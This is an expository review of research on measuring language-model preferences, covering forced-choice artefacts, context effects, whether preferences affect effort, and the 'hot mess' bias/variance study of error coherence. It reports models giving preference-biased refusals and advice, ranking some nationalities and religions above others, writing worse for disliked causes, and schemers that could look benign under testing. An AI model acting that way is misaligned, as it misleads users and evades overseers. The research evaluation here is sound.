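Defer: c_defer

Suppose the penalty is 1 for diagnosing a condition the patient doesn't have, 4 for missing one they do have, and 0.5 for deferring. If p is the probability that the patient has the condition, ruling it out has the lowest expected penalty when p is below 12.5%, and diagnosing it does when p is above 50%. In between, deferring does. Without knowing p, we could not tell whether a model deferred because it was unsure about the patient or because it gave mistakes a very large penalty.

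Yamin and colleagues used the logit formula to estimate the costs that best explained each model's decisions. As with any logit fit, only the ratios between the costs are meaningful. The researchers then counted how often the model took the action with the lowest expected cost:

| Model | Using the costs it reported | Using the costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
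|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The first column shows that the models described their own priorities poorly. All of them exaggerated how much worse they considered a false negative than a false positive. The second column suggests moderate consistency, but the figures are hard to interpret without a baseline. A model that always deferred would score 100%, because a deferral cost close to zero would explain every decision, and some models deferred almost every time in some domains.

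The third column suggests that much of the apparent noise was not noise. In the high-reasoning version of GPT-5, a quarter of the original decisions did not fit. All of them fitted when the researchers added to the prompt the probability that the model had given in a separate conversation. The model may not have been using that probability when it made its original decisions. But adding a probability also changed the fitted costs. Models deferred less often, as if deferral had become more costly.

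Yamin and colleagues tested whether they could predict how much models would benefit from being given the correct probabilities. Predictions that kept the original costs correlated negatively with the actual improvement (−0.26). When the researchers re-estimated the costs from the new decisions, the correlation rose to 0.75. The prompt was meant to change only the model's beliefs, but it also changed how the model seemed to weigh the outcomes. Telling models which costs to use worked better, although the fitted costs still moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. Small errors in the reported probabilities do not seem to explain these results, since random errors of about 10% changed the typical cost ratios by no more than 2.5%.

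### What forced choices can and cannot show

A forced-choice experiment can test whether a model ranks its options or chooses at random and, if the tester varies the order, whether it simply tends to pick the first option. The evidence for consistent rankings is good on both counts. A few hundred values could not explain thousands of choices between outcomes or tasks unless those choices followed a common pattern. The result is strongest where the researchers controlled what the options had in common, as Buchanan and Foster did with risk and return. With real questions and jobs, the models may be responding to a different feature that occurs alongside the one the researchers labelled.

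The scores are relative, so a model that "avoids" ethical judgements chooses them less often than the alternatives, but might readily make them if nothing else were available. The design also prevents a model from declining both options. Llama 3.1 70B gave about a quarter of its probability to tokens other than the permitted labels, and the models in the medical study often deferred when they could. If Yamin and colleagues had allowed only two answers, they would have recorded a diagnosis in each of those cases.

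Comparing the strength of preferences between models is even harder, because the scores depend on both preference strength and the amount of noise. In Buchanan and Foster's study, the response to value, κ, was nearly 40 times as large for Gemma 4 as for Llama 3.1 8B, so Gemma's choices would look far more consistent even if both models ranked every investment identically.

The choices also do not show where a preference came from. Wang and colleagues argue that many of the preferences they found, including the aversion to tedious work, are emergent, meaning that the goals of training do not easily explain them. The models' rankings of question categories had a typical correlation of 0.79, which could point to a common source. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that similar training text makes models' values converge. Wang and colleagues could not test either idea because they did not have access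 to the models from before developers trained them to be assistants. Comparing the models before and after that training would show whether it created the aversion to tedious work, strengthened it or only partly removed it.

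## Experiments that change the wording, the setting or the stakes

The choice experiments on language models mostly used short prompts with two options and no way to decline. If a ranking comes from the model rather than from this question format, it should stay the same when details unrelated to the options change, and it should help predict what the model does elsewhere. Since 2025, several groups have tested this by varying the wording of the question, the task around it, or what depends on the answer.

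### Variation within and between prompts

Suppose a tester asks three coding agents whether they would rather fix a bug or write documentation. The tester uses two wordings with the same meaning, equally often, and repeats each many times. All three agents pick the bug in half of the runs:

| Agent | Picks the bug, wording 1 | Picks the bug, wording 2 | Overall | Variance within prompts | Variance between prompts |
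|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Mixed | 80% | 20% | 50% | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Switch | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |

To get the last two columns, we write p_w for the share of runs in which the agent picks the bug under wording w, and p̄ for the overall share. Then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_w(1 − p_w) + average of (p_w − p̄)²

The left side is the total variance of a yes-or-no choice. The first average on the right is the variance within prompts, and the second is the variance between prompts. Error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variation between runs, is based on a similar split.

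Anyone who knows the wording can predict the "switch" agent perfectly. This is another hidden-condition case, with the wording as the condition instead of the full disk.

To measure how much of the variance comes from the wording, a tester has to run each prompt several times. With one run per wording, every measured p_w is either 0 or 1, so a model that answers at random looks the same as one whose answer depends entirely on the wording. Even with ten runs for each of ten wordings, the shares for a model that picks between two answers with equal probability would vary by chance, with a variance of 0.25/10 = 0.025. The tester has to subtract this amount, a tenth of the total variance, before concluding that the wording matters.

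Turning off sampling can make a tiny difference in probability look like a complete reversal of preference. Suppose a model that answers in one word picks the bug 51% of the time under one wording and 49% under the other. At temperature 0, it will always pick the bug under the first wording and never under the second.

### Changing the answer format

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and compared their answers with those of people in 15 countries. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for an option's number instead of its text, often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). A researcher trying to find out which country's values a model shares could therefore get a different result just by reversing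 the order of the options.

The same researchers had models rate job applicants' cover letters, rewritten in pairs to express opposite cultural values such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the ratings on three of six cultural dimensions. So did changing the model's assigned role between hiring manager, job applicant and career coach, although people in these roles might reasonably want different things from a letter. The models ran at temperature 0, so some of the instability in both experiments may come from near-ties rather than reversals of strong preferences.

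Khan and colleagues also revisited Mazeika and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. They asked the model to compare lives from 11 countries on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, this time at temperature 1. GPT-4o chose the midpoint for every pair. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, it ranked the countries unequally, much as it had in the original study.

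Khan and colleagues conclude that such rankings are largely a product of the question format, but their evidence better supports a weaker conclusion. They showed each pair in both orders, so an indifferent model would have had no reason to keep favouring the same countries. Something about the countries seems to influence the choice when a model has to pick one. On the five-point scale, this tendency does not override the answer that all lives count equally, an answer that training may well have encouraged.

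### Stated principles and choices in context

An agent may also endorse a principle in general and ignore it in a particular case. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote 23 general questions and paired each with several concrete scenarios. One general question is whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about occupations. In separate conversations, the model must choose "she" or "he" for a nurse and for an engineer.

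Gu and colleagues used ten paraphrases of the general question to estimate how often a model endorses each principle, and its choices across the scenarios to estimate how often it follows that principle. The two rates differed by 37 percentage points on average for GPT-4.1 and by 35.5 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Some of these gaps are not inconsistencies. One general question is whether people put physical attractiveness above financial success when choosing a partner. In the matching scenario, the model takes the role of Peter and says which of two women he likes. The first answer is a belief about people in general, so it need not match the second. In another case, the model says whether sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable, then decides whether a car should swerve to avoid five pedestrians in two scenarios, one where it would hit one person and one where it would hit two. A model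 that swerves only in the first may have a threshold. The measure also pools all the scenarios for a principle, so it can't distinguish a model that has a rule for applying the principle in half of them from one that applies it at random.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) showed how much the gap between stated and revealed preferences depends on whether a model may decline to choose. They tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and justice. The models stated their preferences by comparing the values in the abstract, and revealed them by choosing between actions in 3,000 dilemmas where the values conflicted. In some conditions the models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", neutral answers that the researchers left out of the rankings.

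| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varies widely between models |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Markedly higher (for Llama 3.1 405B, about 0.7 instead of 0.2) |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The improvement in the second row makes sense if many forced answers reflect weak preferences. A model that barely favours privacy over justice still has to pick one, and the ranking gives that pick the same weight as a strong preference. When models could answer neutrally, they did so on between 48% and 100% of the abstract questions, so the remaining answers came from the comparisons where their preferences were strongest.

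The apparent contradiction in the third row between what the models say and what they do mostly reflects missing data. Some models gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas, which left few choices to rank, and "depends" is a sensible reply to many dilemmas. A researcher who reported only one of these three conditions could make the same models look hypocritical or principled, depending on the condition.

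Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own stated ranking of values into its instructions before presenting the dilemmas. If the models' choices had departed from their stated values for lack of a reminder, this should have helped. It brought choices closer to the ranking for a few models and moved them further away for many, including every model in the Claude family.

### Changing the task around the question

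In ordinary use, a model often makes a judgement as part of a larger job. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) embedded pairwise choices in four writing tasks (a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog script) and compared the results with those from asking the question on its own. Five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, made more than 1.2 million choices.

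In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four were matters of taste, such as which country "has better vibes", and two were factual (democracy and life expectancy). The researchers tested every model and trait for differences between each pair of settings, and found significant differences in 37% of the 300 comparisons. For Llama 3.3 70B, they also tested the effects of paraphrasing the question and changing the temperature:

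| What changed | Significant differences | Number expected by chance at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| The surrounding task | 22 of 60 | 3 |
| The wording | 3 of 30 | 1.5 |
| The temperature | 8 of 150 | 7.5 |

Changes of task therefore produced far more detectable differences than chance would, while changes of wording and temperature produced about as many as chance would. These counts don't measure the size of the differences. On matters of taste, the gap between the average ranks of richer "Global North" countries and the rest moved by 1.9 places on average. Compared with their average across the settings, all five models leaned further towards the Global South in the video script and further towards the Global North in the bare question. Noise would not push five models in the same direction. The result also means that the bare question, which most earlier experiments used, is not a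 neutral baseline.

The second experiment applied the method of Mazeika and colleagues to 50 outcomes, including deaths averted, sums of money and the shutdown of an AI system. The broad order was stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings, but 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. Exchange rates also varied, and for the median pair of outcomes the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. Part of that range would appear even if the setting had no effect, because it compares the largest of five estimates with the smallest. The average shift between two settings was a factor of 1.55.

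A high overall correlation can hide reversals that matter to an overseer. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three settings. A safety test that used only the bare question would have missed these reversals.

Trhlik and colleagues do not claim to know whether the models' preferences changed or only their guesses about what the user expected. A model writing a Reddit post, for example, may choose what a typical Reddit user would. The distinction makes no difference for predicting the model's next choice in the same setting, but it matters for predicting what the model will do in an untested one.

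Changing the setting can also change the choice itself. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had models divide money in simple allocation games. Most models favoured equal splits more strongly than people do in similar experiments. When the researchers masked the social context, the models' choices moved towards maximising the payoff. That shift may be consistent with a preference for fairness between people, which wouldn't apply if the prompt no longer suggests that people are involved.

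### Offering a preferred outcome

These experiments all compare one set of choices with another. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, work harder for outcomes they prefer.

The researchers first had each model choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a ranking to its choices. The outcomes were policies, or lives saved among people of various religions, people of various countries, and animals of various species. The rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit, and at least 88.9% for every model and type of outcome, so by this standard the preferences were very consistent. Some were also disturbing. According to the researchers' post about the study, *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, the models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa well above people from Western Europe,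 and atheists and Muslims well above Christians.

The models then wrote persuasive essays, grant proposal summaries and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese texts into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as a conservation project that would save 60 giant pandas, if the model's entry won. Each comparison used two prompts that differed only in the outcome, which came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one prompt and the bottom third in the other. A panel of three language models judged which text was better without seeing what the sponsor had offered. The judges saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers excluded ties.

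If the models had tried harder for outcomes they preferred, the texts they wrote for those outcomes should have won clearly more than half the time. Across 8,400 pairs, those texts won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

Such a result would mean little if the models could not write better on request or the judges could not tell. Zhou and Ackerman therefore ran three other comparisons with the same tasks and judges:

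| Comparison | Win rate of the first text | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| Urged to make the greatest possible effort against not urged | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" against told it is "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

Urging the model to do its best improved the texts in 25 of the 28 combinations. The researchers had chosen tasks where such an appeal could improve the results. Their post explains that a similar appeal brought no improvement on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, where the models apparently already did their best.

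The harmful causes included research on weapons aimed at particular ethnic groups. Models sometimes refused to write for these causes, and the researchers removed those cases, so the 40.5% figure leaves out the strongest reactions.

Zhou and Ackerman checked several other explanations. Larger gaps between the two outcomes in a model's ranking did not lead to more wins, and even saving 1,000 people did no better as a prize than a competition with no stated prize. Letting the models reason before they wrote essays made no difference. The models were also not already doing their best work for dispreferred outcomes. The appeal for effort had easily beaten ordinary prompts, but texts written for preferred outcomes were no better than those written from ordinary prompts.

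A reader of the post objected that the models could probably tell the competition was fake. The reply was that harmful causes did affect the texts in the same kind of prompt, and that the models' written reasoning seldom showed suspicion. This only partly answers the objection, since training could have taught a model to avoid the topic of weapons, and it might then write worse for a weapons project whether or not it believed any money would change hands.

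The appeal for effort changes what the user is asking for, while the prize only supplies a reason to do what the user has already asked. A model that simply follows instructions would therefore respond to the appeal and ignore the prize. The experiment is good evidence that these preferences did not act as incentives, but it does not show that they have no influence. The interval also allows for a small effect, up to a win rate of about 54%.

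Dislike may affect the models' writing more than liking does. In the pairs with the largest gaps, preferred outcomes did have a significant advantage, which came entirely from the policies. The models wrote no better for favoured policies than when no outcome was stated, so the post suggests that they wrote worse for policies they disliked.

### Advice, refusals and performance

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute had already found that whether a model's preferences predict its behaviour depends on the behaviour in question. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured the preferences of five unnamed models among 72 entities to which a user might donate. The models compared every pair and also ranked half of the entities directly. The two methods gave nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

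In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model which of two entities a user should donate to. The advice closely followed the model's own preferences, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. When the models divided $100,000 among the entities, the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.91.

Advice is closely related to preference, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I support?" are similar questions. The prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own views. The refusals are more surprising evidence. All five models declined to give donation advice more often when the pair included entities they ranked low, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. Nobody had asked them to treat the entities differently, and a user who met only one refusal could not see the pattern.

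The reasons the models gave for refusing also varied with their preferences. Three of the models almost always described the choice as personal in refusals about the entities they preferred most. They did so in only 51% to 61% of refusals about the entities they preferred least, where they cited neutrality more often.

The effects on performance were much weaker. In one experiment, the models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages and were told that correct answers would win money for one of the entities. Two models were significantly more accurate when they favoured the entity, but by less than one percentage point. For one of them, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred. Another model was less accurate when it favoured the entity, an effect that met the preregistered threshold on the smaller set of questions but not on the larger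 one. The remaining two showed no significant link.

The researchers also framed longer agent tasks the same way, using a general test of tool use (GAIA) and a set of computer security challenges (Cybench). They found no significant effect for any model. These experiments used only ten entities per model and five runs for each task and entity, so they could easily have missed an effect as small as the one on the reading questions.

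Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may suppress the influence of preferences on performance. Alternatively, the preferences may be shallow associations from the training text, strong enough to order a list but too weak to affect much else. Their study does not show that the preferences cause the advice, since the same associations could produce both. The researchers also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so the results provide little evidence about deliberate underperformance.

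Both studies found that preferences had little or no effect on effort. They differ in what else they measured, which affects how far one can extend the conclusion in Zhou and Ackerman's post that seemingly misaligned preferences are "likely not a safety concern". A model that ranks nationalities unequally might write equally good essays for all of them and still give biased answers to a user who asks where to send aid.

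### Three readings of a failed transfer

When a measured preference fails to predict behaviour elsewhere, the model may have no preference of the relevant kind, its preference may depend on context, or the measurement may be poor. Each explanation predicts different results:

| Explanation | When the wording or setting changes | In other behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No preference beyond the question | The ranking shifts in no consistent direction | No link, even where the test detects other influences |
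| A preference that depends on context | The ranking is stable within each setting and shifts the same way every time the setting changes | A link, if the tester measures the preference in the setting where the behaviour occurs |
| A poor measurement | The ranking settles down once the tester improves the format | A link appears with a better method, or several behaviours predict each other although the original answers predict none of them |

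The first explanation needs careful wording, because choices as consistent as those in Zhou and Ackerman's study already count as a preference. That preference may not influence anything beyond the choice task. Their writing experiment supports this for effort, because it found no effect of preference even though the same test detected the effects of an appeal, a role and a harmful cause. The donation advice and refusals are evidence that this doesn't hold for language models in general.

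The country rankings of Trhlik and colleagues are the best evidence that preferences depend on context, because the rankings shifted much more often than under paraphrasing and in the same direction for all five models. It is less clear whether context also explains the failure in the writing competition, where Zhou and Ackerman used preferences they had measured with stand-alone questions. One could test this by asking each model, inside the competition prompt, which of two outcomes the sponsor should fund. If the ranking changed there, the researchers may have offered the wrong prizes. If it stayed the same and the texts were still equally good, context would be a less likely explanation.

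Poor measurement would have to mean more than random error in the rankings. The two methods that Slama and colleagues used correlated at about 0.91. The random error this implies would weaken a link with performance by only about 5%, since a correlation shrinks by the square root of the measure's reliability and √0.91 is about 0.95. The rankings would have to be systematically wrong, for example because a forced choice turns indifference into an apparent preference. The improvement that Mahajan and colleagues got by allowing neutral answers is consistent with this.

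Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) provide further support in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They had models play three games that set private gain against the common good, such as deciding how much to contribute to a shared fund. They then used inverse planning with a planner that can make several kinds of mistake. This let them estimate together the weight each model gave to its own payoff, the payoffs of others, inequality and the environment, and how it departed from the best play, for example by planning only one step ahead, repeating its last action or making random lapses.

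The models also took 15 standard tests of the same preferences. The results did not consistently predict how the models played, but a description fitted to one game still had some predictive value in the others. The models played under 24 assigned personas, each with set priorities, so some of the consistency between games may have come from following the persona. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the models also had the personas during the standard tests. But the fitted descriptions include habits of play as well as preferences, and a habit such as repeating the last move could carry over between games without any shared goal.

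## Repeated runs: separating consistent error from scatter

The experiments so far mostly look for a pattern across different questions. A tester can also ask a model the same question many times and see how its wrong answers vary. If the model makes the same mistake every time, the mistake has a steady cause, possibly a goal. If the mistakes differ from run to run, it is harder to see what goal they could serve. A much-disputed study from January 2026 developed a measure based on this idea and argued that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of an unintended goal.

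### The hot mess theory

Many worries about advanced AI concern a system that skilfully pursues the wrong goal. In an essay, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that this assumes smarter systems will also be more coherent, with behaviour that serves one consistent set of goals. People seem to be the smartest creatures on Earth, yet they sabotage their own plans and keep changing what they want. He proposed the "hot mess theory of intelligence", which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

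He tested the idea on 14 people he knew with research backgrounds in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed 60 entities: machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people (including one of the four) ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Nobody knew the hypothesis or ranked both qualities. The entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence, and this was true within each of three groups: living creatures, organisations and machine learning models.

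Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, perhaps because the question combined several ideas, including how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A large company has many more goals than a thermostat, so a single utility function explains its behaviour less well, even if its departments work well together. Sohl-Dickstein also noted that people may mistake a clever animal's plans for incoherence because they don't understand them.

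Incoherence would not make a powerful agent harmless either. In the forum discussion *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, one reader noted that the argument seems to assume that a smarter agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also more coherent. Sohl-Dickstein's own rule of thumb counts against that assumption. He suggested that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability times the share it applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 100 that applies a fifth of it coherently would then have an effective capability of about 20, twice that of a fully coherent agent with a capability of 10.

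### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions about coherence with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the five authors, who did the research through a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. They split a model's average error into two parts and defined error-incoherence as the share that comes from variance:

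error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the individual answers scatter around that average.

For a question with four options, we can write each answer as a list of four numbers. If A is right, the correct answer is y = (1, 0, 0, 0), and a run that answers B gives f = (0, 1, 0, 0). If f̄ is the average of f over all runs, then

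average of |f − y|² = |f̄ − y|² + average of |f − f̄|²

where |…|² is the sum of the four squared differences. The equation holds because f − y is the sum of f − f̄ and f̄ − y. Squaring this sum also produces a cross term, but that term averages to zero because f − f̄ does.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer, A, in 40% of runs and B, C and D in 20% each. Its average answer is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), so its squared bias is 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48. The squared distance from the average is 0.48 for a run that answers A and 0.88 for a run that gives any other answer. The variance is 0.4 × 0.48 + 0.6 × 0.88 = 0.72, and the error-incoherence is 0.72 / (0.48 + 0.72) = 0.6. The table compares this model with four others.

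| Answers when A is right | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A 40%, the others 20% each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Each option 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| A 99%, B 1% | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| B whenever a certain cue appears (20% of contexts), otherwise A | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The variance equals the probability that two runs disagree, and the error equals twice the probability that a run is wrong. So if a model makes only one kind of mistake, its error-incoherence equals its success rate. The coding agent that keeps a file in 92 of 100 runs would score 0.92, whether it deletes the file by accident or only when the disk is nearly full.

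Hägele and colleagues say a score of 1 means that errors are random. With squared error, however, a model that guesses blindly among four options scores only 0.5, far below a model that errs once in 100 runs. For most of their main results on multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of the score based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence and asked models for a probability for each option. Under that version, the blind guesser would score about 0.93 if it answered with single letters. The two versions showed the same trends in the study, so whether a score rises or falls is more informative than its level.

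### The tasks and the runs

The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all since superseded. Each task had a definite target:

| Task | Target | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | The right option | 30 runs per question: ten sets of worked examples in the prompt, three runs with each |
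| SWE-bench Verified (500 repairs to real software) | Every unit test (a small automatic check of the code) passes | 30 runs per repair |
| Questions about a model's own attitudes, such as whether it minds being disconnected | The answer labelled as safe | 30 runs per question |
| A simulated optimiser | The lowest point of a mathematical function | 4,096 starting points |

The researchers ran each GPQA question 100 times and found that the overall averages settle at around 30 runs. They warn that this may not hold for individual questions, where more runs could turn up rare answers.

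### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

The study's most robust finding is that error-incoherence rises with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it takes. This held across all the tasks and models. In one example, which the researchers picked because it was among the most variable, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers about being disconnected in almost every run. The researchers also removed the answer options from such questions and converted the models' free-text answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. These answers generally scattered more when the reasoning was longer, but without a correct answer for comparison, the researchers could measure only the amount of scatter, not its share of the error.

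Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so difficulty could explain the trend. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum about AI safety and rationality, thought the result was almost inevitable. Harder questions cause more blunders, but there is no reason to expect them to make a model pursue a wrong goal more often, so the share of error due to blunders should rise.

Hägele and colleagues tried to rule out difficulty as the explanation by comparing runs on the same question. They split each question's runs at the median reasoning length. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer runs had much higher error-incoherence.

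Another critic on LessWrong replied that this may reflect the questions rather than the models. A short argument may make only one wrong option look plausible, while a long argument can lead to any of them. Suppose a model is right in 60% of both its short and its long runs. If its mistakes in short runs are always B, the error-incoherence of those runs is 0.6. If its mistakes in long runs are spread evenly over B, C and D, the figure is 0.73. The difference comes from how many wrong answers the question allows. The critic accepts the correlation, which is the main experiment's only claim, but not the conclusion that long reasoning makes models less coherent.

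Another experiment in the study supports this caution. When the researchers raised the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think for longer, accuracy on GPQA improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning therefore does not seem to scatter the answers by itself. An unusually long run may result from whatever makes the answer uncertain, such as an early mistake or a question with several tempting options. The researchers also looked for signs of self-correction by counting how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" in its reasoning. More frequent use went with higher error-incoherence on MMLU, but they found no clear link on GPQA and leave the mechanism open.

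### Larger models

The effect of model size was less consistent. The researchers grouped MMLU questions by how much reasoning the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model needed to answer them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. On easy questions, their variance fell faster than their bias, so the remaining errors became more consistent. On the hardest questions, variance fell more slowly than bias, so error-incoherence rose. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not show the rise on the hardest questions.

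The calculation also assumes that every answer key is correct. A mislabelled question would look like a consistent error even if the model always answered it correctly. As real mistakes become rarer, mislabelled questions make up a larger share of the apparent errors, which could explain part of the trend on easy questions.

Hägele and colleagues got a clearer result from a simulated optimiser. They trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables. At each step, the model received its current position and predicted the next move. They then let each model make 2,048 moves from each starting point and measured how far from the lowest point it ended up. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the models learned the right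 objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

These models ran at temperature 0, so the same starting point should always lead to the same endpoint. The "variance" is therefore variation between starting points. Anyone with the model and the starting point could predict the error exactly, so this experiment does not show that the larger models behaved more randomly.

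RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that error-incoherence stayed the same or fell with size in most of the experiments. He also argued that the small optimisers missed the target because they lacked ability, so their bias has little to do with having the wrong goal. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the overall result depends on how one weighs the experiments, since incoherence clearly rose in two of three settings. Those two were the 2023 survey and the simulated optimiser, so the results for real language models are mixed.

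Sohl-Dickstein also defended using toy systems, because trends in a model's overall error often extend from small models to large ones. He trusts such measurements more than thought experiments about superintelligence. But trends in the split between bias and variance have not been shown to extend in the same way, and their direction differed between easy and hard questions. The study's revised summary calls the relationship between intelligence and incoherence "inconsistent" and claims only that scale alone is unlikely to eliminate incoherent errors.

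The two sides also disagreed about Hägele and colleagues' theoretical argument that only a vanishingly small share of all possible dynamical systems (systems that move from state to state by a rule) optimise for a fixed goal. RobertM replied that systems that write grammatical English are also vanishingly rare, yet training produces them. Sohl-Dickstein agreed and said this was his point, because developers have to work for every such property. He added that they work to reduce overall error and put no meaningful pressure on how it splits between bias and variance. The exchange doesn't settle which comes first in training, a stable goal or the intended one.

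### Averaging over runs

If errors scatter, averaging several runs should help. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As expected in theory, averaging E answers divided the variance by E and left the bias unchanged. The model in the table that answers A in 40% of runs has a squared bias of 0.48 and a variance of 0.72. Averaging ten of its answers at a time reduces the variance to 0.072 and error-incoherence from 0.6 to 0.13. A majority vote over many runs would almost always pick A.

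Neither method would help with a model that always answers B, so the split between bias and variance shows whether repetition is a useful remedy. Hägele and colleagues point out that repetition often isn't practical for agents, because averaging over other attempts doesn't restore a file the agent has deleted.

Averaging also lowers the score without changing the model, so a low score may reflect only the procedure around the model. A model with scattered answers could become part of a very consistent system if somebody adds a vote over its repeated answers.

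### Small errors with high scores

RobertM mainly complained that the ratio ignores the size of the error. He imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence is close to 1, but that would not reassure him that the model has no goal contrary to his interests. A model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent.

Sohl-Dickstein replied that the measure deliberately separates the type of error from its frequency. He would rather face RobertM's imaginary model than one with the opposite split, because any unintended goals the former pursued would be less likely to agree across copies or over time. Both points are fair, but the ratio still depends partly on how often a model fails. If a model makes only one kind of mistake on a question, cutting its failure rate from 20% to 2% raises error-incoherence from 0.8 to 0.98,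 even if the cause of the mistake is the same. So an overseer needs to know the bias and the variance as well as the ratio.

RobertM also objected to the word "incoherence", which ordinarily suggests a confused agent with no stable aims. One of the study's authors accepted this criticism and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The author distinguished this from the number of errors a model makes and from whether its errors within a single run fit together. The authors then revised their summary to refer to incoherence in errors. *From drift to hot mess failures*, a later proposal for testing long tasks, uses the narrower label for the same reason.

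Another commenter pointed out that the measure may count deliberate randomness, like the goalkeeper's, as incoherence. The randomness looks like error if the tester's target is a particular move, but not necessarily if the target is a good average result.

### When a strict rule counts as scatter

RobertM argued that the study largely assumes away deceptive schemers, systems that behave well under observation while pursuing a different goal. Sohl-Dickstein disagreed. In his view, a schemer's failures would be almost all bias, because it consistently brings about an outcome that its developers do not want.

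That is true only if the tester holds the schemer's conditions fixed. The last model in the table answers B whenever it sees a certain cue and A otherwise. On GPQA, each question appeared with ten sets of worked examples. If the cue were in two of them, the model would answer B in 6 of the 30 runs and score 0.8, although nothing about its behaviour is random. If the cue were always present, the model would always answer B and score 0. If the cue never appeared in testing, the model would make no errors and have no score. RobertM made a similar point in the discussion when he said that schemers could look incoherent but friendly during measurement.

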